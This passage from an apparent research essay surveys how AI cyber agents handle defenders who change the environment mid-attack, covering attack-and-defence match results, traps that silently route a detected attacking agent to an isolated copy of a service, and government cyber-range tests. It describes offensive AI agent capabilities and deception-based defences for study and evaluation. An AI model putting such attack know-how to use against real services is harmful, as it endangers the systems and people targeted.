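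A match has three 20-minute rounds. Each round starts with new flags, but repairs from earlier rounds stay in place. If the opponent fixes a flaw mid-task, an attack that relied on it in round one may fail in round two. Agents also lose points if their service stops doing its normal job, so they can't win by blocking everyone.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could each solve the same 30 tasks within two attempts when working alone against undefended targets. By the third round of matches on those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol captured flags 52% of the time, Opus 4.8 37% and GLM-5.3 35%.

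The separate-ability view predicts both this large drop and the differences that emerged between models that looked equal on static tasks. But the static tasks may have been too easy to reveal those differences, as in the AGNI tests. The matches also added a time limit and the work of defending. And a correct repair blocks that attack, so some of the missing captures would have been impossible for any agent.

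In one recorded match, a repair stopped an attack that the opponent was replaying. In another, the attacker found a way around the repair. The published totals don't show how often each happened, or how many times an agent replayed an attack that no longer worked before changing its approach.

However, replaying an old attack once is often the right choice. After losing a round, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the next one 44% of the time, and the other models lost it 62% of the time on average. An attacker that had just broken in could usually expect to break in again, though not necessarily by the same route. Replaying an attack is a sign of a stale belief only when the attack fails and the agent keeps repeating it.

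Speed also matters. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured its opponent's flag after 0.7 minutes and repaired its own service at 1.2 minutes. Its opponent, Opus 4.8, understood the flaw at least as well and found two variants of it, but deployed all three repairs together at 18.9 minutes, far too late to protect its flag. Opus 4.8 never captured a flag in that match.

CyberArena also compares successive models in the same scaffold, which the STT-Arena results did not. Claude Opus 5 scored 8.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 6.5 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash. These gains support the view that newer models cope better in changing environments, but the score gives equal weight to attacking, defending and keeping the service running, so the improvement may not be in how the models respond to change. Attack and defence ability were also strongly correlated (0.85), which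 suggests that general skill explains much of the ranking.

An older comparison is weaker evidence that adapting is a separate ability. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that leading models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40% in attack-and-defence contests, and it describes the difference as a gap between knowledge and adaptive capability. But answering a question and breaking into a defended service differ in many ways besides whether the environment changes, so the gap doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from adapting. A good match between model and scaffold also improved results in these contests by up to 2.6 times.

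### Changes that produce no error

The defences described so far give the attacker some sign of trouble, such as a refused login or a silent host. A defender can also make a change after which everything still appears to work. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a defender agent uses the service's source code to plan a set of traps. Once a client falls into a trap and the system confirms it as an attacker, a router sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the service.

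An attack that works on the real service can keep working on the copy, so the attacker may see one success after another. Its belief that it is dealing with the real service was true before the switch and is false afterwards, so it is a stale belief in the strict sense, and no error message will correct it. The attacker's apparent success hides both this false belief and, if the router is reliable, the absence of any other route to the real service, so it has little reason to look for one.

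An attacking agent may continue even when it suspects a trap. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Prinos and colleagues (2026) in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. GPT-4o sometimes behaved similarly in FrozenLake. If stronger agents share this weakness, defenders could exploit it even against an attacker that notices the change.

### Tests by laboratories and government institutes

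Developers and government institutes also test models on realistic networks, but these tests reveal little about stale beliefs unless they include an active defender and record how the attacker reacts. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, regularly uses cyber ranges in which an agent works alone through many steps towards a goal, such as finding protected data. One of its exercises compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs. Results like these show how far agents can get, but not how they respond when someone takes their access away.

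*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) used a range with no active defender and explicitly limits its findings to planning, execution and recovery in that setting. *Big Enough to Break Out* is similarly limited because it excludes runs in which the target or network failed.

In March 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the regional round of a US student cyber defence competition, where teams try to protect their networks while human organisers attack them. Claude was defending, so the contest tested how it handled an attacker's changes rather than a defender's. A defender needs up-to-date beliefs just as much as an attacker does, since an intruder can also change passwords, but the result can't show whether a defender's changes stop an attacking agent.

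Attackers have also improved since the Opus 4.6 experiments. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's finding that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did significantly better than the trend AISI had estimated in February 2026. Stronger models could favor either side. An attacker might find the gaps that Opus 4.6 missed on the military network, but a defender might also have remembered to change the passwords on the company's monitoring system.

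Ghifiardi's lab shows that the missing experiment on stale beliefs is feasible. In one check, which involved no language model, a fixed script with a valid key triggered an alarm and lost its access about 0.3 seconds later, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. Researchers could give a strong model a valid key, cancel that key once the model had used it, and leave a different route open. The log would show whether the model ever looked for another route, and how many times it tried the cancelled key first.
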